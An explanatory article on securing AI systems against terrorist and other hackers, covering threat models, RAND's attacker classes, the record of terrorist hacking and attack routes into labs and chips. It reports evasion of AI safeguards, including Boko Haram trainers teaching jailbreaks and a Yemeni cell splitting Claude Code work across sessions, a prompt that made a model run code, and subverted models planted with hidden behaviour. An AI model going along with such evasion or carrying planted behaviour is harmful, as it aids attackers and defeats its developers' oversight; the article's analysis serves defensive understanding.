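# Securing AI Systems Against Terrorist Hackers, and Why No Complex Software Is Unhackable

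## What does it mean to hack an AI system?

Computer security protects computers, and the information on them, against people who mean harm. AI security is the branch that covers the models behind chatbots and automated programmers, along with the machines, companies and employees that keep those models running. Hacking such a system means making it do or give up something against its owner's rules. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to try. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with AI models, also names terrorist organisations as possible attackers, along with disloyal employees and AI agents that pursue aims their makers never gave them.

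Security engineers have a saying that no complex software is unhackable. AI systems consist largely of complex software, so if the saying is true, somebody with enough skill and patience can get into any of them. Whether it is true depends on what counts as the system, who the attacker is and what "unhackable" means.

### The parts of an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI that most chatbots run on, is trained on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code. Developers scrape much of this training data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers therefore have less exclusive control over the data than over the rest of the system. Anyone who can edit a page that a developer scrapes can add material to the training data.

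The training code turns the data into a model. Its core is a simple loop that gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word a little more likely. The loop repeats trillions of times. A great deal of software surrounds it, some written in-house and some taken from outside, like the free machine-learning library PyTorch. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the codebases of leading AI labs at up to billions of lines. The code also holds much of a company's know-how, though never all of it. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), know-how is also in documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

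A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model has learned, and whoever has a copy can run the model. For a leading model, they fill terabytes of storage. RAND argues for guarding them above all else because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief avoids paying for the training. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement the weights fit into, but this is a much smaller secret, and a skilled person might infer it from the structure of the weights.

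Training and running a large model takes thousands of accelerators, chips built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, housed in data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the data. Outside traffic enters through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor the other zones from the management zone. The accelerators must load the model's weights into memory whenever it answers anyone, so the weights cannot stay locked away. Each server also has a small second computer on its motherboard, which administrators use to restart or reconfigure the machine remotely. This computer works independently of the main operating system, so an intruder who controls it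 operates beneath most of the usual protections.

Customers don't see any of this. They reach the model through a serving interface, either a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A gateway behind the interface checks who sent each request, passes it to an available machine, filters inputs and outputs, limits each customer's usage, and keeps a log.

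Increasingly, the model also has tools. An agent is a model that works in a loop. Its output triggers an action, such as searching the web, querying a database or running code, and the result becomes input for the next step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of such applications to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. An agent can therefore follow an instruction on a web page that it was only supposed to read.

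An AI system also depends on people. Engineers, contractors and administrators hold the passwords and approve changes, and they rely on chip makers, cloud companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, since agents now act inside the company with their own permissions.

There is no settled boundary for what counts as part of an AI system. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), a think-tank report, lists seven components of the data supply chain alone, including the software kits that outside programmers use to build on a model. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling, the suppliers and the staff to a separate effort. That is a sensible division of labour, but a data centre could follow all of their advice and still be compromised by a cleaner who has a key.

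### Vulnerabilities, exploits and threat models

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security rules. NIST's online glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and several involve violating a security policy. Most bugs, such as one that prints a date in the wrong format, are not vulnerabilities, but a bug that shows one customer's messages to another is.

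*The Coming AI Hackers*, published by the security technologist Bruce Schneier on his site Schneier on Security, describes how hackers from the Chinese military breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The hackers found that Equifax ran its complaints website on Apache Struts, a free software package that had a vulnerability. They got in with an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something the rules forbid. In this case it was a specially crafted web request. Most of the damage came afterwards, when they found ordinary usernames and passwords in the network and used them to open further parts of it. Over four months they took personal data on 147 million people.

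The makers of Struts had published a fix for the flaw, but Equifax had not installed it. A zero-day, by contrast, is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only previously unknown flaws, but until a fix exists, users are exposed whether or not the maker knows of the flaw.

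The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can send something into it, read something from it or touch it. NIST's *attack surface* entry places these points on the system's boundary, so new features tend to add more of them. An assistant that answers typed questions takes input from its user, but if it is given access to the user's email, anyone who knows the address can also send it text.

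A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. A complete one can be as short as "a thief who has stolen the laptop, does not know the password and wants the photographs". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI labs. The attacker in its threat model is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's scale of attackers runs from amateurs to states of this kind, and terrorist groups fall somewhere on it.

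### What an attacker may want

Security specialists traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read something, integrity means nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means it works when its users need it. US federal law defines information security by the same three properties (text on GovInfo). An attacker might want to violate any of them in an AI system.

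Stealing the weights breaks confidentiality. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in early 2024. In both cases, someone with legitimate access seems to have passed the files on, without any need for a break-in. The loss is permanent because no one can recall the copies.

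An attacker may prefer to corrupt or disable the system. Corruption violates integrity, and Banerjee and Aarne divide it into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, which the developer can notice by measuring performance. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker's ends, such as making a coding assistant write subtly insecure programs for certain customers and good ones for everyone else. Subversion is much harder to notice because the model still does well in tests. Disabling the system violates availability. An attacker might flood it with requests chosen to need as much computation as possible, or attack the data centre's power and cooling. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability fairly well, because an outage costs the company money the same day. They find integrity the most neglected of the three.

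The remaining aim, misuse, does not fit this scheme. Suppose a terrorist opens an ordinary account with a chatbot and coaxes it into helping with a weapon, which its developers had trained it to refuse to do. Nobody has copied the weights or tampered with the model, and the service never went down, so all three properties are intact. But the attacker has used the system for something its owner prohibits. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add misuse as a fourth kind of attacker goal for generative AI. The federal statute can also accommodate misuse, since its definition of a security incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies".

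Distinguishing misuse from theft is useful because a defence against one may do nothing about the other. RAND's study covers only theft of the weights and explicitly excludes integrity, availability and misuse through legitimate interfaces. A company could meet the study's highest security level and still run a chatbot that a patient user can persuade to answer any request. A successful theft, however, also defeats most of the measures against misuse, because whoever steals the weights can run the model without filters, logging or an account that the company could suspend.

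### What "unhackable" would mean

A system is unhackable if no attacker within a stated threat model can break a stated rule. Without both the threat model and the rule, "unhackable" has no definite meaning, even for a very small system.

Suppose someone encrypts a file with a random 12-character password, drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard, and the rule is that nobody else may read it. An attacker has a copy of the file, hardware that tries a trillion passwords a second, and a year to spend. There are 94¹², or about 4.8 × 10²³, possible passwords, and the attacker can try about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ of them in a year, so the chance of finding the right one is roughly 1 in 15,000. Strictly, the rule should allow for a tiny chance of a lucky guess, as cryptographers' guarantees do. If the encryption method has no flaw, the file is secure against this attacker.

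Now suppose the attacker has instead planted a program on the owner's laptop that records keystrokes. The file, the password and the encryption are unchanged, but the attacker can read the file as soon as the owner next types the password. The rule matters just as much. If the rule were that nobody may destroy the file, encryption would not help, because anyone who can reach the disk can delete the file without knowing the password.

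The chips in AI data centres present the same problem on a larger scale. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. A chip may therefore meet all of its maker's security claims and still leak the weights to someone with physical access and the right instruments. Whether this makes the chip insecure depends on whether such an attacker belongs in the threat model, and a lab that expects spies should include one.

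The claim that no complex software is unhackable is therefore trivially true if attackers can bribe every administrator and seize the building, and trivially false if they can do nothing. Defenders can also make it false by making the computer unusable. *Why Security is Hard*, a set of lecture notes by Young, quotes Fred Chang, a former research director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that the only real protection for a computer was to switch it off, encase it in cement and bury it a hundred feet down. This would keep its data secret but make the computer unavailable. The claim is worth discussing only for software that does useful work and for attackers who might realistically target it.

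Even then, people mean two different things by it. Some mean that perfect security is impossible in principle. Young, who teaches computer science at the University of Texas, puts this cautiously: perfect security is "probably impossible in any useful system". Apostol Vassilev, the NIST catalogue's first author, goes further. According to Boutin's *NIST scientist uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, he argues that conventional security models cannot make an AI system completely secure. His argument rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 results, which showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It matters exactly what such arguments establish, because the claim that every program has a hole is far stronger than the claim that no single method can secure every program.

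Others mean only that nobody has ever achieved perfect security in practice. In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, Schneier (1999) wrote that he did not believe software makers would ever get security right, because systems were growing more complex faster than anyone could fix them. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. If a system has 1,000 components, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an exploitable hole, the chance that none of them has one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 components it is about 1 in 22,000. Real components are neither independent nor equally risky, but adding more of them still makes a hole more likely. People who set standards for AI labs write as if they don't expect perfect security. When RAND (2024) announced its study of model weights, its co-author Sella Nevo said that security "is never perfect", and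 Thiergart and colleagues require only that their strictest level "could plausibly thwart" the best-equipped states.

A single complex program without holes would refute both readings, but it is hard to see how anyone could recognise one by observation. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. A program with no known break-in for twenty years may still have a hole that nobody has found, or one that somebody found and kept secret. Showing that a program has no holes would therefore require a proof, and a proof covers only the rule and the threat model written into it.

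## How capable are terrorist groups as hackers, and what does AI add?

Terrorists range from a lone sympathiser with a laptop to movements that govern territory and have a state's support. A defence that stops a lone sympathiser may barely slow such a movement. RAND's scale helps to compare their capabilities by sorting attacks into five classes, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind them.

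| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
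| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access but fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's resources, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
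| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The steps between classes are very uneven. In labour alone, an OC3 operation takes a few person-years, an OC4 operation a hundred and an OC5 operation several thousand. The scale classifies operations rather than organisations, so a skilled gang's untargeted attacks count only as OC1 or OC2.

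RAND put such different attackers into OC3 because defending against them takes about the same investment, so the class doesn't describe any one of its members well. For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 types of attack was for each class. The OC3 score reflects whichever member of the class is best at that attack. A high score for an attack from inside the company may reflect what a disgruntled researcher could do, and a high score for breaking in over the internet may reflect what a criminal syndicate could do, while a terrorist group might be unable to do either. If a terrorist group lacks money and trained hackers, its operations belong in OC1 or OC2, even if it is very dangerous in armed attacks.

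The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 study of AI know-how thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, since these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. RAND's scores describe a single operation, but if each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. However, the 2024 scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary defences, so a well-guarded AI lab should be harder to attack than they suggest. RAND also judged eight of the 38 attack types likely infeasible for anyone below OC4.

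### The record of terrorist hacking

Governments disagree about who is a terrorist. *Beneath the Surface* (2024), a report by the United Nations crime and counter-terrorism bodies UNICRI and UNOCT, lists the lack of an agreed definition among its main difficulties. The United States has designated the Islamic State, Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist organisations. The known hacking by these groups and their sympathisers is mostly defacement, data theft and espionage.

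Defacement, which includes taking over someone's account to post propaganda, needs the least skill. In January 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, and posted messages supporting the Islamic State. The takeover was embarrassing, but the hackers had not entered any military network.

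Data theft can do more harm. In the summer of 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American company's server and picked out about 1,300 soldiers and government employees from its customer records. He passed their details to the Islamic State, where a British hacker named Junaid Hussain published them as a list of targets. An American court sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison.

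Hamas and Hezbollah have gone further into espionage. In 2017 and 2018 the Israeli military reported that Hamas operatives, posing online as young women, had persuaded soldiers to install apps that turned their phones into listening devices. ClearSky, an Israeli security company, reported in 2021 that hackers it linked to Hezbollah had got into some 250 servers around the world, many of them at telephone and internet companies. That campaign took organisation and patience but apparently no zero-days. The hackers exploited known flaws in servers that nobody had updated, as the hackers who stole Equifax's data did.

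Destructive attacks, which erase data or disable machines, are much rarer in this record. In the best-known one, in April 2015, hackers using the CyberCaliphate name forced the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and damaged its systems. French investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to Russia, so it was probably not the work of terrorists.

There is no well-documented case of a terrorist group killing anyone through a cyberattack. Ferizi's theft was meant to lead to murders, but someone with a weapon would still have had to commit them.

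It is hard to say how reassuring this is. UNICRI and UNOCT stress how difficult it is to establish who carried out an attack and why, so some terrorist hacking may have been recorded as ordinary crime. Such misclassification is more likely for theft and espionage than for destruction, since terrorists usually want people to know what they have done. Military strikes have also killed or targeted the groups' specialists. An American drone strike killed Hussain within weeks of the list's publication, and in May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers.

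### Tools and access from others

A group without skilled hackers can buy hacking tools and services. UNICRI and UNOCT describe a trade called cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals sell their tools and expertise to customers who may have little of either. A customer can pay to have a website flooded with traffic until it fails, or rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some sellers operate like ordinary software companies, with developers, engineers and technical support. The trade began on the dark web, hidden sites that people visit using software that conceals their identity, and has since spread to messaging platforms such as Telegram.

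UNICRI and UNOCT argue that this trade undermines the old assumption that terrorists pose little danger online because they have little skill. They found that people who act from belief, and not purely for money, do business with cybercriminals in these markets. That description also covers political hackers who have never hurt anyone, so the finding shows that the market is open to terrorists but not that a terrorist group has bought a serious attack there.

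Price is one limit on what terrorist hackers can do. RAND gives $500,000 as an illustrative cost of buying or developing a Chrome exploit that lets an attacker run programs on a victim's computer, which is half the budget of the largest OC3 operation and fifty times that of an OC2 operation. An exploit is also only one step in an attack. The Equifax hackers needed months inside the network after their first request succeeded, and a buyer without experienced people could waste an exploit by getting caught the next day. Some equipment is cheaper. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device if somebody plugs it in.

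A sympathetic employee could do that and much more, and one in the right job might be more useful to a terrorist group than ten outside hackers. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of a lab's research team, who may have little money or hacking skill but already has access to sensitive systems. Its list of attacks includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting an accomplice hired. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about many exotic attacks but broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

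State sponsors could give terrorist groups the most help. JISS (2025), an Israeli security think tank, lists cyber tools from states among the military technology that reaches terrorist groups. According to RAND, states with large hacking programmes maintain reusable exploits and infrastructure, so another attack takes them far fewer resources than it would take a newcomer. Lending these to a terrorist group would therefore take few extra resources, but it would be risky. Defenders who catch an attack can study it and fix the flaw, and the state then loses the exploit too. The state may also face retaliation for whatever its client does. A sponsor therefore has more reason to provide training and ordinary tools than its best zero-days. If it does commit its own specialists and infrastructure, the operation belongs in OC4, even if the attackers act in the terrorist group's name.

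### What groups have done with AI

The most detailed evidence on a terrorist group's use of AI comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. The interviewees came from both of Boko Haram's main factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province and its rival, JAS.

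Members of both factions described using commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They asked for help identifying and repairing captured weapons, designing explosives, planning attacks and reviewing them afterwards. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter on AI's appeal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." One former fighter said that the group used to send 200 men on a mission but had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Other questions sound harmless out of context. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that former members told Juelich they had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, then practised until they could do it and attacked.

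Both factions had set up specialist units that put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally had no direct access and had to send their questions up the chain. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to the Islamic State faction's camps and taught commanders how to write requests and how to jailbreak a model, which means phrasing a request so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. When a chatbot refused, trained users rephrased the question or asked their trainers for help. When a company blocked an account, they moved to another, so banning one account does little to stop a group organised this way.

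Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made any otherwise impossible attack possible. Her interviewees were recalling events after they had left the group, and a fighter who credits a chatbot with a bigger explosion cannot know what the bomb-makers would have worked out without it. The models were also old by the standards of 2026. According to eNCA, the study covers 2023 and 2024, with one former member able to speak about 2025, so developers may have strengthened their safeguards since. (Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to roughly these years, but Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026, which fits better with the other details.) The study is good evidence that a terrorist group can organise itself around AI and get past some refusals,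 but none of the reported uses is hacking, so it leaves open whether such a group could break into a computer network.

A case from Yemen shows more technical ambition. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile projects, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen and is listed by the United States as a terrorist group, but it is hard to imagine such a programme there without their consent.

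The cell used Claude Code, a version of the model that writes and runs software, in place of human programmers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the engineers hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. They eventually test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours they asked Claude to work out why.

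Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the engineers had by then built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban doesn't stop them from using it. They also already had hardware and expertise, so the case is evidence that AI can replace scarce programmers on a capable team, but not much evidence of what it could do for beginners. Models have also become better at this kind of work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models from a year earlier would have been worse at optimising a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

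For hacking itself, the best evidence comes from criminals and spies. In the same report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. It cites a political hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy, each of whom sustained a campaign against many victims. Until recently, such a campaign would have taken a skilled team.

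Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It sees only what people do with its own models. None of the hackers it describes belonged to a terrorist group, but the political hacker is a worrying precedent because they had a cause and lacked a state's resources. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers' technical sophistication had become a less reliable guide to how dangerous they were. Models can now do much of the work of hacking without a skilled human. During security tests in 2026, models from several leading developers broke into real companies' systems.

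### Does AI make weak attackers strong?

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would make it easier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and political hackers to break into systems and gather information. That prediction seems to be coming true in Anthropic's cases, and the company expects more attackers, from lone individuals to organised groups, to adopt the same methods.

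People who study terrorism are often less alarmed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that terrorist groups are conservative users of technology. They work under pressure, with little money and few engineers, and a failed experiment can expose a whole network. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and effective. When terrorists do adopt something new, it is usually a commercial product already in wide use, as social media was when the Islamic State took it up. CSIS therefore expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with low-level attackers becoming modestly more competent.

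This reflects a view that many attacks fail because the attackers panic, make mistakes or cannot organise transport, and that a chatbot cannot do much about any of these problems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a 2026 study of how smaller wars affect the dangers of AI, accepts that AI appears to lower the knowledge barrier to catastrophic weapons, but argues that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. Groups also need materials and organisation, and those that depend on local people for recruits and money have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. The study adds that wars could make groups more capable by producing experienced fighters who carry their skills elsewhere. Juelich's foreign trainers were spreading AI skills along similar routes.

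Even sceptics such as Broekaert and Clarke call AI a novel and dangerous tool in terrorists' hands, in a Hudson Institute essay on the limits of the "pandemonium" narrative about AI and the Islamic State. Work by Broekaert and Webber, summarised by Small Wars Journal, found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. More than a billion people now use AI, so we would expect some increase even if it gave plotters no advantage. CSIS cites the case of a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, who according to Indian investigators had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. We cannot tell from such cases how much the chatbot added to the videos.

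The argument that AI gives terrorists only modest gains is persuasive for bombs and shootings but weaker for hacking. A bomb-maker needs chemicals, a place to work and steady nerves, and may not survive a mistake, whereas a hacker needs a computer and can practise on their own machines, then fail repeatedly against a real target from another country. The main shortage in hacking is skilled labour, which AI agents supply. CSIS's argument about motive is stronger, since groups that want public fear may see little reason to swap a dependable bomb for a data theft that few people notice. Terrorists may therefore remain weak hackers for some time because they put their effort elsewhere, even as the skill becomes easier to acquire.

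RAND's classes give a rough measure of how much AI could increase terrorist groups' hacking ability. The definitions compare an operation to a number of skilled people working for a certain time, and AI agents can now do some of those people's work. A reasonable guess is that a competent individual with good agents could match the online part of an OC3 operation, which RAND equates to the work of ten professionals. The agents would not provide a recruit inside the company, an accomplice who can enter the building, or the infrastructure that a state builds over decades. RAND's experts scored the classes in 2024, before agents could do this work, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

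An AI company is an unlikely first target for such a group. To steal and use a leading model, the group would have to copy terabytes of data without getting caught, then find expensive hardware to run the model. It could sell what it stole, an option RAND notes for thieves who cannot use stolen AI know-how themselves, but that would be an odd way to get a weapon. Boko Haram's units and the engineers in Yemen got what they wanted from powerful models by opening accounts.

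## Where can attackers get into an AI system?

An attacker who wants more access than an account gives has to break in. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed a route if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases of it.

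| Category | Routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a fix; known flaws without a complete fix; single zero-days; zero-days in bulk |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords or keys; using one foothold to gain further access |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or login methods; deliberately planted weaknesses; bugs in the access software; stolen master secrets |
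| Bypassing the main security system | Configuration mistakes; less protected copies; less protected ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; tampering with their supply chain; prompts that make a model run code; working out weights from answers; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching computers kept off the internet; side channels; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
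| Physical access | Entering server rooms; planting devices; reaching equipment elsewhere; defeating electronic locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | Bribery and persuasion; extortion; placing job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access that its leaders approve |

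The experts scored the feasibility of attacks from 1 to 5, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. In RAND's example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance.

The eight routes that RAND judged likely infeasible below OC4 probably take a state's resources. For example, RAND expects only a few states to be able to break widely used encryption schemes, and a military takeover needs something like an army. Most of the other 30 routes are presumably open to someone in OC3 or below, though that may be a disgruntled employee rather than a terrorist group.

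### The ordinary routes

Most of the ways to attack an AI lab would apply equally to a bank. The most direct is to run a program on a computer the attacker should not control. If the target keeps its software up to date, the attacker needs a flaw that has no complete fix yet, such as a zero-day. RAND gives market prices for zero-days from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and a buyer or discoverer may be able to use one for years before anyone else finds the flaw. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. A state with access to dozens of zero-days can also break the monitoring software and the second line of defence.

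Logging in is often easier for attackers than exploiting a software flaw. In 2022 an attacker tricked his way past Uber's login checks, including an app meant to confirm each employee's identity, and then used the company's own security software to run code on more machines. Criminals charge $400 a month for a service designed to defeat such checks.

Some attackers target the system used to check who can be trusted. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and made false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Other attackers find a way around the security system. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally created such an opening in 2023, when they published a link that gave access to far more than they intended. It exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords, backups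 of employees' computers and over 30,000 internal messages. AI labs are prone to this kind of mistake because training leaves behind many intermediate copies of a model, and a researcher may make another copy for a week's work and forget it.

Keeping a computer off the internet closes many of these routes, but people still carry data in and out. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to attack such computers over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One of RAND's experts said that even secret government networks came into unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

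Physical access can be surprisingly easy to get. Thieves trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, posed as night cleaners at its London office and installed devices that recorded what employees typed. Attackers can also get in less conspicuously through a supplier. The hackers who took financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target first broke into the company that looked after its heating and air conditioning.

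The last category is recruitment. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. RAND stresses that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for and can choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. This matters a great deal for terrorist groups, because hardly anyone at an AI company would knowingly help one. But an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help somebody who claims to be campaigning for a slowdown.

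### Software and chips built for AI

RAND suspects that AI infrastructure is more vulnerable than other kinds because it is new, developers build it in a hurry, and it relies on a lot of unaudited code. Attackers have already exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use to run their models. They compromised models, accessed sensitive data and stole computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In December 2022, someone added a malicious component to a test version of PyTorch, and the component copied sensitive data from machines that installed it.

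Attackers can get in through the model itself if other software acts on its output. MathGPT, an online application, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn math questions into short programs, which it then ran. One user gained access to the application's internal settings by writing a question that made GPT-3 produce a different kind of program.

Attackers can also exploit shared chips. Cloud companies rent the same hardware to many customers, and a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which researchers revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in an accelerator's memory. That data might include a model's weights. Whoever runs the machine can see even more. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a model's weights and its users' questions ordinarily sit unencrypted in the host computer's memory while the model works. Anyone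 with enough control over the machine can read them, including through the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory it uses so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and running the expected software. A lab can check the attestation before sending its weights to someone else's data centre.

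Published papers disagree about whether Nvidia's newer accelerators encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unprotected but that its successor, the B100, encrypts it. The 2026 benchmarking paper also describes weights as encrypted in the memory of the newer generation, Blackwell. *CloakLM* (2026), however, describes the weights as unencrypted in accelerator memory on both generations, with the hardware controlling only who may read them. If that is right, an attacker who gets past the access rules can use the weights without decrypting them.

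Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the processors that host these accelerators. They built a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the data that passes. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The data was encrypted, but Intel's method always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text, so they could recognise values when they recurred. From these repetitions they worked out the secret key used for the processor's attestations. They could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and present an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. A lab that trusted the attestation alone might send its weights to a thief. Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the encryption in existing processors with an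 update. Both Intel and AMD say that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

Other attacks need only software. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected traffic inside AMD processors so that the built-in security processor recorded the protection as set up when it was not. They could then read and alter the protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack works every time. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes another flaw in five generations of AMD chips that lets an attacker get around the protection without reading the memory. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that fixes for its server chips had been available since July 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported three more attacks from the second half of 2026: DDRop, which affects both Intel and AMD, and Mior and Skyfall, for which AMD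 planned to send some of the fixes to server makers only in November and December.

Almost all of these attacks require deep control of the machine or physical access to it. A terrorist group would first have to break into a cloud company or recruit someone in its data centre, which is much harder than finding $1,000. But the attacks reduce what such a recruit would need to know and carry.

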